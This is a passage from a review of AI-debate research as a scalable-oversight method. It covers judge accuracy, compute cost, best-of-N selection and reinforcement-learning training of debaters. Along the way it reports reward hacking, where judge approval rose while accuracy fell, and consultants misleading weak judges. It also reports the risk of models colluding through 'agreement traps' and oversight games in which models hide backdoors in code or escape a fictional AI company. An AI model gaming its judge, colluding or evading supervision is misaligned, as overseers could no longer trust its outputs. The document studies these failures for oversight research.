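| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

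On tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, every judge did best when it could read the article itself. On tasks where nothing was hidden, Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Going by those two judges, debate gave a small benefit or none.

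Most of the computation may have been unnecessary. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one did not significantly affect accuracy, and neither did using a single draft of each speech instead of the best of four. The team did not test the two changes together, but if the combination doesn't reduce accuracy either, a debate needs 3 calls instead of 31.

Kenton and colleagues also tested letting the model argue for the answer it prefers, as it would in practice. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, that answer was correct 84% of the time. Consultants convinced the judge about equally often whether they were right or wrong. In debates, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected a few more of the correct ones. Because 84% of the answers were correct, a one-point drop in the judge's accuracy on correct answers cancels a gain of about five points on wrong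 ones. Overall accuracy can therefore stay flat or fall even as the judge gets much better at noticing errors, which is what matters most for training a model.

### Ten times the cost of an answer

One critic complained that the paper did not discuss compute requirements and passed on an estimate by Claude. If all the models took the same compute to run, a debate would use 8 to 10 times as much compute as asking the judge directly, and consultancy 6 to 8 times as much. Drafting several versions of each speech or using larger models as debaters would multiply the compute further.

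A member of the team, who had not checked the figures closely, replied that debate is a training method. The developer runs debates during training, and the trained model then answers each question once, without a debate. Suppose training takes a million debates, each using as much compute as ten answers, and the model then answers a billion questions. The debates would add 1% to the compute used for the answers.

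The reply is convincing for a widely used model, but it does not help a developer who wants to run a debate about each answer a deployed model gives, a possible use that the same researcher mentioned. It also does not reduce the compute that experiments need. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), which tested debates about images, lists the many calls to large models as a practical limitation.

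### What debate should have to beat

The critic also pointed out that a weak judge would score best by simply trusting Gemini 1.5 Pro. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong measure because such a judge provides no oversight.

They measure instead how much a model gains by arguing for the true answer:

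score difference = log(p for the true answer) − log(p for the false answer)

Here p is the probability the judge assigns to an answer after the model has argued for it, so the two values come from separate runs. If the judge assigns 0.8 to the true answer in one run and 0.6 to the false answer in the other, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29. A judge that accepts every argument assigns 1 both times, so the difference is 0 and honesty gives the model no advantage.

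Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this measure on 100 grade-school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a calculator that only some of the arguing models could use. Debate scored highest. Consultancy scored below the judge working alone, which suggests that beating consultancy is a weak test of a protocol. One judge and 100 easy problems are too few to rank the protocols.

### Five pairs on code and logic

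Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, never forced a model to defend an answer it did not choose, which made consultancy harder for debate to beat. In debate, a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, and both then make two rounds of speeches. A weaker model judges whether the solution is right. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The judge sees the whole problem in both setups, so it is less capable than the proposer but has the same information.

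The problems were 976 programming tasks from the CodeContests+ dataset, where a correct program must pass hidden tests, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a correct answer must match a hidden grid exactly.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For the verdict "right", precision is the share of approved solutions that really are right, and recall is the share of right solutions that the judge approves. F1 combines the two:

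F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "wrong". It penalises a judge that always gives the same verdict. A judge that approved everything Claude Opus 4.6 proposed for the puzzles would be correct about 61% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems solved alone, debater and judge | Macro-F1 with consultancy | Macro-F1 with debate |
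|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points on the first three pairs and had no significant effect on the other two. For the larger Qwen pair, the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The smaller figure is the safer estimate, because the original instructions told the 35-billion-parameter judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to check the solution independently, which made it reject too many correct programs when no critic was present. The other two gains among the first three pairs are also imprecise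 with only 120 puzzles, with 95% confidence intervals of about 6 to 23 and 6 to 26 points.

On the three successful pairs, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. If the verdicts were used as rewards, approving a wrong solution would train the model to produce more like it, while rejecting a correct one would only withhold a reward.

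### A counterexample the judge can check

Elasky and colleagues describe a programming problem that asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's program rejected a request as impossible only if s was less than n, but the sum can never be below 2n − 1, the value for a tree in which every other node hangs directly from the root. Without a critic, the judge traced the supplied examples, found no fault and approved the program. When a critic pointed out that n = 3 and s = 3 is impossible because the minimum is 5, the judge worked through that case, confirmed the flaw and rejected the program.

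In a debate between two copies of gpt-oss-120B, the critic correctly said that the program failed when n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks in which the program handled n = 0 as a special case. The program contained no such special case, but the judge confidently overruled the critic.

From such transcripts and the scores, Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps if two things are true:

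- The critic is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees the solution alone.
- The judge checks what the critic says and does not merely summarise it.

In the three successful pairs, the critic had a clear advantage over the judge, and the judge's macro-F1 in debates came within 3 points of the critic's. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, or better by less than a point. In the transcripts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the judges in these two pairs also carried out their own checks less often with debate than with consultancy. The share of correct verdicts that included such a check fell from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. For the three successful judges, it was at least 88% under both protocols.

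All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, as models often are, but critiques from two of them made no difference. Being better at checking is therefore not enough to explain when a critic helps.

However, these five pairs don't show that both parts of the condition are necessary. Three pairs met both parts and two met neither, so either part alone would separate them equally well. The evidence for checking is also weaker, because the reported rates cover only correct verdicts. In a post rewritten in June 2026, Elasky and colleagues report that the recall of Qwen3.5-35B, one of the judges that nearly always seemed to check, fell from 0.88 to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The questions that critics get wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the fall. Even so, Elasky and colleagues concede that judges may largely be accepting the critic's answer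 without checking it, which works because the critic is usually right.

### The pair a small laboratory would choose

With the smallest of the five pairs, Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3-4B, debate changed macro-F1 by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −3.4 to 3.1). The experiment was large enough to detect a gain of about 4.6 points. With the next larger Qwen pair, debate raised macro-F1 by at least 7 points on the same problems. A group with little hardware would probably pick the smallest pair and could reasonably be confident in its null result for those two models, but it would be wrong to conclude that debate doesn't help in general.

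More questions would not correct this mistake, because the problem is that too few model pairs were tested. A small test beforehand might prevent it. Elasky and colleagues recommend taking a few problems with known answers, comparing the critic's verdicts with those of the judge alone, and reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This recommendation is based on the same five pairs whose results it explains, so it has not yet been shown to help in choosing new pairs.

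Even the larger Qwen pair takes little compute. Qwen3.5-122B uses about 10 billion of its parameters for each token. If each answer, critique and speech takes 10,000 tokens, the debaters need about 1.2 × 10^18 operations for all 976 programming problems, or 49 minutes on one GPU at the speed assumed earlier. Generating text is slower than training, but even at a tenth of that speed the rental would cost about $13. Having enough memory to hold a model of that size is a greater obstacle than the number of operations, but a group can pay a company to run the model instead.

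### One critique instead of a debate

The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges of the three successful pairs gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases. The full debate takes seven model calls: a solution, the critic's opening, four speeches and a verdict. The shorter version takes three, one fewer than consultancy, in which the proposer gives two speeches.

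Extra computation does not explain the benefit either, because a second model helped only when it evaluated the disputed solution. In a preliminary test on the programming problems, adding a second consultant that solved the problem independently and defended its own solution did not significantly help the larger Qwen judge, and it lowered the smaller judge's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

These results apply to labelling answers with existing models. Models trained to debate might make better use of the later rounds, and dropping those rounds to save money would then lose that benefit.

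### Objections to the five pairs

A reader of the post questioned the choice of macro-F1. Judges tend to approve more solutions in consultancy than in debate, and macro-F1 gives higher scores to balanced verdicts even when they are guesses. For example, if half of the solutions are right, a judge that approves a random 50% of them has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that approves a random 90% has 0.40.

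In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated that if the larger Qwen judge had given random verdicts on code at the same approval rates, debate's advantage would have been about 1 point, far less than the 14 they had found. They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones, which is 50% for any judge that guesses. For this pair, debate raised balanced accuracy by 14.3 points and plain accuracy by 7.6. Plain accuracy rose by about 11 points for each of the two puzzle pairs. The gain is therefore real, though its size depends on the metric.

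Another reader noted that each judge came from the same model family as its critic. Related models may understand each other's arguments unusually well, which would exaggerate the benefit, or they may share blind spots, which would hide some of it. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were more likely and said they would test judges from other families.

The most serious objection is that a critic who is free to agree is not really debating. The reader who had questioned macro-F1 called the set-up a "scaffolded grader". The theory behind debate relies on competition to give each side a reason to expose the other's lies. Here the critic was cooperative and tried to find the truth, so the experiment shows that a weak judge can use honest help from a stronger model. It provides little evidence about a stronger model that tries to mislead the judge, and such a model could serve as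 both proposer and critic and agree with itself. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format is not adversarial. They chose it to allow a fairer comparison with a consultant who is free to choose its answer, and they plan to train models in both formats.

Faulty answer keys can also distort these experiments. In earlier work by Elasky and colleagues on a programming dataset called BigCodeBench, debate seemed to make judges much worse: after a debate, they approved 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The team then had models, with some human help, review all 1,140 tasks and found problems in 646. Under one task's instructions, both the first and last day of a period counted, so 1 to 10 January was ten days, but the test's expected answer was nine. A program that followed the instructions failed, and a judge who correctly approved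 it was counted as deceived. Repairing the dataset took far more work than running the debates.

### How strong the judge has to be

According to the June post, debate helps when the judge is above a capability threshold, whereas the paper states that raw judge capability does not predict which pairs benefit. Both can be true if the threshold differs between tasks, as the post says further down. In the table above, Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5 solved the fewest problems alone, yet both benefited, so no single threshold fits all five pairs. However, they worked on much harder problems. Among the three judges of code, the one that benefited was also the best at programming, but two or three judges per task are too few to locate a threshold.

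The maths results that Elasky and colleagues added in June make the evidence less clear. They count the two larger pairs, Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B, as successes because debate beat consultancy. But the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate beat consultancy for this pair because the proposer's speeches in consultancy misled the judge, not because the critic helped it. The larger Qwen judge scored higher with debate (0.690) than when it saw only the solution (0.641).

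A judge can also be too strong to benefit. Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts on code with Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, so that it matched the debaters. Debate's gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1, shrank:

| Judge | Original instructions | Simpler instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.3 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Debate scored between 0.83 and 0.85 in all four cases, while consultancy rose from 0.69 to as much as 0.82. Debate brought the smaller judge to roughly the level the larger one reached almost by itself. A developer who trusts the larger model could use it as the judge and skip the debate.

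The 2024 results fit the same pattern. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate made both the weakest judge and the judge as strong as the debaters less accurate, and significantly helped only a judge in between. Small models also did badly in the study by Carro and colleagues, although people became more accurate after debates. Debate probably helps judges that are strong enough to follow the critic but weak enough to need it, and how strong that is depends on the task.

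Other work from 2026 looks at the debate format itself. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies free-form debate, while Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a cooperative alternative. They collected 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to an expert-level question and one of them was right. In debate, each model had to defend its answer for five rounds, whereas in disagreement resolution the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer.

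The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which got about 20% of these questions right on their own. They reached 49.2% with debate, about what they would get by picking one of the two answers at random. They reached 57.0% when each model made its case without seeing the other's, and 62.1% with disagreement resolution.

The judge contributed very little to that last figure, because the two models reached agreement in about 98% of cases and the judge then almost always accepted their answer. Disagreement resolution is therefore mostly a way for strong models to settle on an answer between themselves. It still did slightly worse than always accepting the better model's answer, which was right in 64.6% of cases. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and they warn of "agreement traps" in which both settle on the wrong answer. A weak judge would have no defence if two models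 did this deliberately.

Judge strength mattered here too. With one pair of debaters, Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges by how well they did alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges. Cooperation helped most when the judge could not follow an argument, and debate worked better when it could.

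### Fitting a curve to the capability gap

A handful of pairs cannot show how supervision changes as the gap between models grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with four games. In each, a Guard plays the supervisor and a Houdini tries to defeat it. They described the results with Elo ratings, which come from chess:

Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

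Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of games.

Engels and colleagues had models play both roles against one another and gave each model a separate rating for each role in each game. They compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected a model's game rating to stay flat while the model was too weak to understand the game, then rise in a straight line as its general rating increased, and finally level off when there was nothing left to improve. A simple counting game showed all three parts of this curve. For the other games, they used simpler versions of the curve where the data did not show every part.

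| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | What happens as general ability rises | Estimated success of supervision across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers who vote on whom to expel | Both roles improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade the judge, who is the Guard | The judge improves and the debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide harmful behaviour in a program that passes its tests | Both roles improve, the Houdini faster | 10.0% |
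| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | The Guard improves and the Houdini stays mostly level | 9.4% |

On three of the four question sets that Engels and colleagues tried, better judges won more often but better debaters did not, which is encouraging for debate. On the fourth, win rates changed little with the skill of either the judge or the debater.

The percentages in the last column refer to a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next, until the chain has covered the whole 400 points. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If three steps each have an 80% chance of success, all three succeed only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the number of steps that gave the best result for each game.

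Debate's 51.7% is only 1.7 points above chance, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates. A random player almost never wins the other three games, so their lower percentages aren't directly comparable. Under the Elo formula, a 51.7% chance of winning a single game corresponds to an advantage of only 12 points for the judge. The slopes of the lines suggest that debate may well be the most promising of the four, but these percentages don't measure how much safer it is.

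This design, unlike a weak-to-strong grid, needs only the models' outputs, so Engels and colleagues could include proprietary models and cover a wide range of ability. The number of games grows with the square of the number of models, because every Guard plays every Houdini. Engels and colleagues ran 50 games per pair for Wargames. At that rate, ten models would need 5,000 games and twenty would need 20,000.

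Using the fitted lines to predict how well much stronger systems can be supervised requires several assumptions. The lines must stay straight beyond the models tested. Chatbot Arena ratings must reflect general ability, although they partly measure what people like. The steps in the chain must be independent, meaning that a flaw missed at one step does not make the next more likely to fail. For debate, the two debaters must also keep opposing each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

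The flat line for debaters is also the one that training could most easily change. Engels and colleagues told models to play the Houdini but did not train them for the role, because many were proprietary models that the team could not fine-tune. A model that had practised against the same judge thousands of times might find weaknesses that a more capable model would miss on its first attempt.

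## Estimating the effect of debate training by sampling many arguments

Inference-only debates don't measure the effect of training. A training run would, but it requires access to the model's parameters, and its outcome depends partly on settings unrelated to debate, such as the learning rate. In its 2026 study, *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, the London research team Arcadia Alignment tried to predict the effect of training without doing any. The team had existing models write a very large number of arguments, then calculated what would happen if each side used the ones that did best with the judge.

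Khan et al. and Kenton et al. (2024) had already used best-of-N to make individual speeches more persuasive, but they chose each speech without seeing how the opponent would answer it. Arcadia Alignment scores whole exchanges, so it can choose solutions by how well they survive criticism.

### Forwards to write, backwards to select

One model plays both proposer and critic. For each question, the procedure is as follows:

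1. The proposer writes 50 solutions.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution. Its instructions forbid it to concede that a solution is right.
3. The proposer writes 20 rebuttals to each critique, and may not concede either.
4. A weaker model, the judge, reads a solution with one critique and one rebuttal and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability it gives to "yes", divided by the total for both words.
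5. Selection starts from the last turn. For each critique, it favours the rebuttals with the highest scores. For each solution, it favours the critiques that leave the lowest scores. It then favours the solutions that still score well against those critiques.
6. The team checks whether the selected solutions are actually correct.

Suppose the judge, seeing only the programs, scores a wrong one at 0.9 and a correct one at 0.7. Choosing the program with the higher score then picks the wrong one. Critiques lower the wrong program's score to 0.5 on average, and the strongest critique lowers it to 0.2. The correct program's score falls only to 0.65 on average and 0.6 with the strongest critique. The correct program scores higher in both cases, so adding a critic can help a lot even when selecting the strongest critiques adds no further benefit.

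Always taking the top-scoring solution would let one lucky score decide the result. The team instead calculates how often each solution would win if someone drew n solutions at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, and kept the best. For the solution ranked r from the bottom in a pool of N:

probability of selection = (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With N = 50 and n = 10, the solution the judge rates highest has an 18% chance of being selected, and the ten highest-rated solutions together have an 89% chance. With n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance, so the judge's ratings have no effect. Raising n simulates stronger training without requiring new samples, and n can differ between proposer and critic.

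The outcome that matters here is the accuracy of the selected solutions, not the judge's accuracy. The judge can be wrong about many solutions and still be useful if it tends to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.

### Fifty thousand rebuttals

The three rounds of writing take 50, 2,500 and 50,000 calls, or about 52,500 in total. Arcadia Alignment puts the cost at about $500 a question with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, or just under a cent per call. This is plausible at the batch prices in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which are $1.50 per million tokens read and $7.50 per million written. A call that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 870 would cost 0.95 cents.

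Judging is far cheaper. The main judge, the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B, writes one word per transcript and takes about half an hour on one GPU per question, which costs $3. Human judges would cost $270,000 a question at the $5.40 per judgment estimated for the study by Khan and colleagues.

Rebuttals account for 95% of the calls. The table applies the same price per call to shorter and longer debates, and assumes that the critic would write 20 replies to each rebuttal:

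| Last turn in the debate | Calls per question | Estimated cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | 50 | $0.50 |
| Critique | 2,550 | $24 |
| Rebuttal | 52,550 | $500 |
| Critic's reply to the rebuttal | 1,052,550 | $10,000 |

Each new turn multiplies the compute required by the number of options sampled at that turn. The true increase would be somewhat larger, because the transcript to process is longer at later turns.

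The main experiment used 28 questions, so its debates cost an estimated $14,000, plus less than $100 for one judge. A second set of 30 questions would add $15,000 if the team sampled it as heavily. Neither figure includes the tests with other debaters.

Actual training can cost less than this. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* that a 100-step run on a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model costs $250. But sampling also works on a model whose parameters the experimenters cannot change, and they can reuse the same arguments to test other judges and other strengths of selection.

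### Programs, puzzles and proofs

The questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles), and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step). Arcadia Alignment kept questions on which Sonnet 4.6's accuracy over eight attempts was above 5% but no higher than 60%, which left room for improvement.

Selecting solutions using the judge alone raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On the programming problems, it lowered accuracy even though the judge approved more of the selected programs, so reward hacking occurred without any training.

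Adding a critic often restored accuracy. On programs and proofs, adding critiques without selecting among them lowered the judge's approval and raised the accuracy of the selected solutions. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles, but lowered it on proofs while the judge's approval rose.

Elasky and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from rebuttals. Their critic could agree with a correct solution, whereas Arcadia Alignment's critic had to attack every solution, so correct solutions in Arcadia's study needed a defence more. That may explain the difference in results, but the two studies also used different models and measured different outcomes.

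To check whether the gains came simply from producing more text, the team let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debate contained. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on proofs. The general pattern also held for the 30 other questions, which the team drew at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly only some of the time.

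### Selecting the strongest critiques

Selecting among the critiques made almost no difference to average accuracy in any of the three domains. On programming problems with rebuttals, it seemed to help slightly when selection among the solutions was also strong, but the effect was within sampling error. Arcadia Alignment says its results can't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

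Ten programming problems were enough to detect only a large effect. If the benefit varies between problems with a standard deviation of 15 points, ten problems give an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of about 13 points. Detecting an average benefit of 3 points would take about 200 problems and $100,000. Testing 200 problems without rebuttals would cost under $5,000, but the results hinted at a benefit only with rebuttals.

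Selecting stronger critiques did raise accuracy on five of the ten problems, which Arcadia Alignment attributes to critics that managed to calculate a counterexample. One wrong program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree. In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on a tree with a centre and two leaves, wrongly calculated an answer of 6 and noted that the formula gave the same result. The judge scored the program at 0.59. In a strong critique, the critic tested the same tree, gave the correct answer of 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the score fell to 0.

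Both critiques got the answer wrong. It is 5, because the first step always reaches one leaf and getting from there to the other takes four more steps on average. The formula does fail on this tree, so the judge reached the right verdict, but it relied on faulty arithmetic. Selection favors whatever lowers the judge's score, which in this case was a persuasive but incorrect calculation.

On another problem, selecting critiques made accuracy worse. Even the strongest critique there found no input on which the program failed.

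A follow-up analysis posted with the study separated two effects of having more critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, because it gives a more reliable score for each solution. Picking out the most damaging critiques did very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. The main results average the judge's scores over 50 critiques per solution, even for the critic without selection. In a training run, a solution might get only one critique, so its reward would be much noisier, although training also averages over many steps.

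### What the budget ruled out

To save money, the team turned off Sonnet 4.6's hidden reasoning. If hidden reasoning added 3,000 tokens to each call, the cost per question would rise from $500 to about $1,700. Without it, a critic starts listing flaws before working out whether they are real, and often withdraws several before finding a genuine one. By then the judge may distrust the critic. This may be why selecting critiques showed no benefit, so the result is weak evidence about critics that can reason before they answer.

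One-word verdicts also reduced the compute needed. Selection requires finely graded scores, which the probabilities of "yes" and "no" provide in a single pass. To produce such scores, a judge that reasons before answering would have to judge each transcript several times. Eight verdicts on each of 50,000 transcripts would total 400,000 per question and allow only nine different scores, so many solutions would tie. The team used only open-weight judges because it needed these probabilities.

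Arcadia Alignment tried a reasoning judge on the programming problems, with eight verdicts per transcript. The findings about selecting critiques and rebuttals held. However, selecting against the judge alone gave better accuracy than before, so the earlier damage came partly from making the judge answer without reasoning.

Searching only the promising branches would take fewer calls. But changing the strength of selection for either player would then change which branches were searched, so the team could no longer generate one set of arguments and vary n afterwards.

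### How closely selection resembles training

Best-of-10 uses about as many samples per question as one step of reinforcement learning, and training normally takes many steps, so best-of-10 might understate the effect of training. Arcadia Alignment answers that selection changes the model's outputs directly, while a training step changes them only slightly, by updating the parameters. It points out that selection raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 points and in some settings was strong enough to exploit the judge.

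Arcadia Alignment also relies on a comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper trained reward models to imitate a larger one that stood in for human raters, then optimised a language model against the imitations using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. For a given score from the imitation, the larger model's score was similar under both methods, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. Arcadia Alignment therefore expects the relation between win rate and accuracy to carry over from sampling to training better than the accuracy itself does. But the paper studied one model against a fixed reward, and Arcadia Alignment accepts that the comparison is less straightforward when a critic is learning too.

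Their work also gives a formula for how far best-of-n moves a model from its usual outputs, measured as KL divergence:

distance = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 10, the distance is 1.4. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the true gain grows roughly with the square root of this distance, until the amount of data used to train the reward model limits the gain. If debate follows the same rule, doubling the gain from best-of-10 would require best-of-740. Sampling 740 solutions with the usual critiques and rebuttals would cost about $7,400 per question.

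Selection also can't find tactics the model never writes. A tactic that appears once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.5% chance of turning up among 50 solutions, whereas training can make it more common step by step, as Wells and colleagues point out. For drawing pictures with code, *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that matching 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning would take about a million samples per problem.

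Best-of-N and reinforcement learning can also differ in which judge works best. Best-of-N depends only on how the judge ranks the answers, so a judge that ranks them perfectly is always optimal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) proves that such a judge can still work worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

The most serious limitation is that selection treats each question separately. A trained model carries what it learns from one question to the next, so a phrase that sways the judge on many questions can become a habit. Arcadia Alignment says its method cannot study this. Leaving it out probably makes debate training look safer than it is, because Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that learning to convince a judge carried over to new questions more easily than learning to do the mathematics.

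Arcadia Alignment considers success when selecting among sampled arguments necessary, but not sufficient, for training to work. Calling it necessary seems too strong if training can find tactics that 50 samples miss. In particular, the lack of benefit from stronger critiques is a poor reason to leave the critic untrained, because debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues.

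## Training models to debate by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, unlike sampling, changes the model's parameters. After each batch of debates, the training algorithm updates the model to make outputs that scored well with the judge more likely, and the updated model generates the next batch.

### What a training run uses up

Reinforcement learning usually needs several attempts at each question, because a single score doesn't show whether an attempt was better or worse than the model's average. If a proposer attempts one problem eight times and the judge's scores average 0.6, training makes the solutions that scored above 0.6 more likely and the others less likely.

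Training with a critic takes more compute, because each of the eight solutions needs a critique before the judge can score it. To train the critic, the judge also scores eight critiques of one more solution. If the judge gives eight verdicts on each exchange, as in Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments, training the solver and the critic on one question takes 9 solutions, 16 critiques and 128 verdicts, compared with 8 solutions and 64 verdicts when training on the judge's scores without a critic.

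Wells and colleagues used a cheaper design, in which both players learn from the same eight debates. Its drawback is that it compares critiques of different solutions. Each training step still covered 64 questions with eight debates each, for a total of 512 debates per step and 51,200 over 100 steps. The longest debates had six stages of up to 768 tokens, including each player's private reasoning. They estimated that a step involved reading about 5 million tokens, writing 2 million and training on 4 million, which cost around $2.50 on a hosted training service, or $250 for 100 steps.

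Counting operations gives a much lower figure. The debater uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters on each token, so the earlier rules of thumb give about 8 GPU-hours, or $13. Slow text generation and the service's overheads and profit margin probably explain most of the difference, so an operation count is a poor way to estimate the cost of reinforcement learning.

The judge in the main runs was small and needed little compute. If an 8-billion-parameter model reads 3,500 tokens per debate, judging all 51,200 debates takes about two GPU-hours. Human judges would have cost about $276,000 at the $5.40 per judgment used earlier. All the training runs described here used a model as the judge.

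A judge that reasons at length can add many tokens. Early in one of DeepMind's runs, the judge wrote about 3,000 words per verdict. Eight such verdicts come to roughly 32,000 tokens, seven times as many as both players write in one of Wells and colleagues' longest debates.

One run is rarely enough. Four set-ups with three random seeds each would cost $3,000 at Wells and colleagues' prices, and they note that a larger or newer model can easily multiply the cost by ten.

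### Self-play on short stories in 2024

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to find that training models to debate made a judge more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). Ansh Radhakrishnan had already used reinforcement learning to train Claude to debate, but judge accuracy did not improve significantly (*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*).

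The NYU team trained Llama 3 8B to argue for assigned answers to questions about QuALITY stories, which the judge could not read. The model first learned from about 2,600 speeches by human debaters (Michael and colleagues) and GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues), then debated copies of itself.

For this second stage, Arnesen and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of standard reinforcement learning, which is harder to set up. DPO trains on pairs of outputs and makes the better one in each pair more likely. At each turn, the debater in training wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Two turns produced four transcripts for the judge and three pairs of speeches to compare. With 1,252 questions argued from both sides, one round of training required 10,016 verdicts from the judge and yielded 7,512 pairs. The team ran two rounds.

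The team trained with LoRA to save memory. Earlier in the project, the researchers had compressed their models to fit on a single A100 GPU. NYU's high-performance computing centre supported the work. Most university groups could probably afford the final training. Writing the speeches and training on them takes about 28 GPU-hours, or $43, if a speech and its story take 11,000 tokens and each round makes one pass through its data. The judge's fees are extra, but OpenAI donated API credits.

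The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, a far more capable model than the debaters, so its only disadvantage was not seeing the story. The team also fine-tuned it on 1,611 transcripts with human verdicts. Before fine-tuning, the judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. In earlier trials, its error rate rose by 10 points when the debater with the wrong answer restated the question and that answer at the start and end of a speech. Fine-tuning removed this weakness.

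After debate training, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 test questions (p < 10⁻⁶). Training a consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such gain. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the trained consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated its first. Debaters' win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The lower correlation suggests that consultants had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

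Rebuttals added little to judges' accuracy. Averaged over all stages of training, judges were right 77% of the time with debate and 75% when they read two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. Debates with one turn, which allow no replies, did as well as debates with two. Judges benefited mainly from seeing evidence for both answers side by side.

Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers, so their experiment could not show whether debate training makes a model answer more accurately. The two 2026 studies let the proposer choose its answer and measured how often that answer was right.

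### A critic that learned to condemn everything

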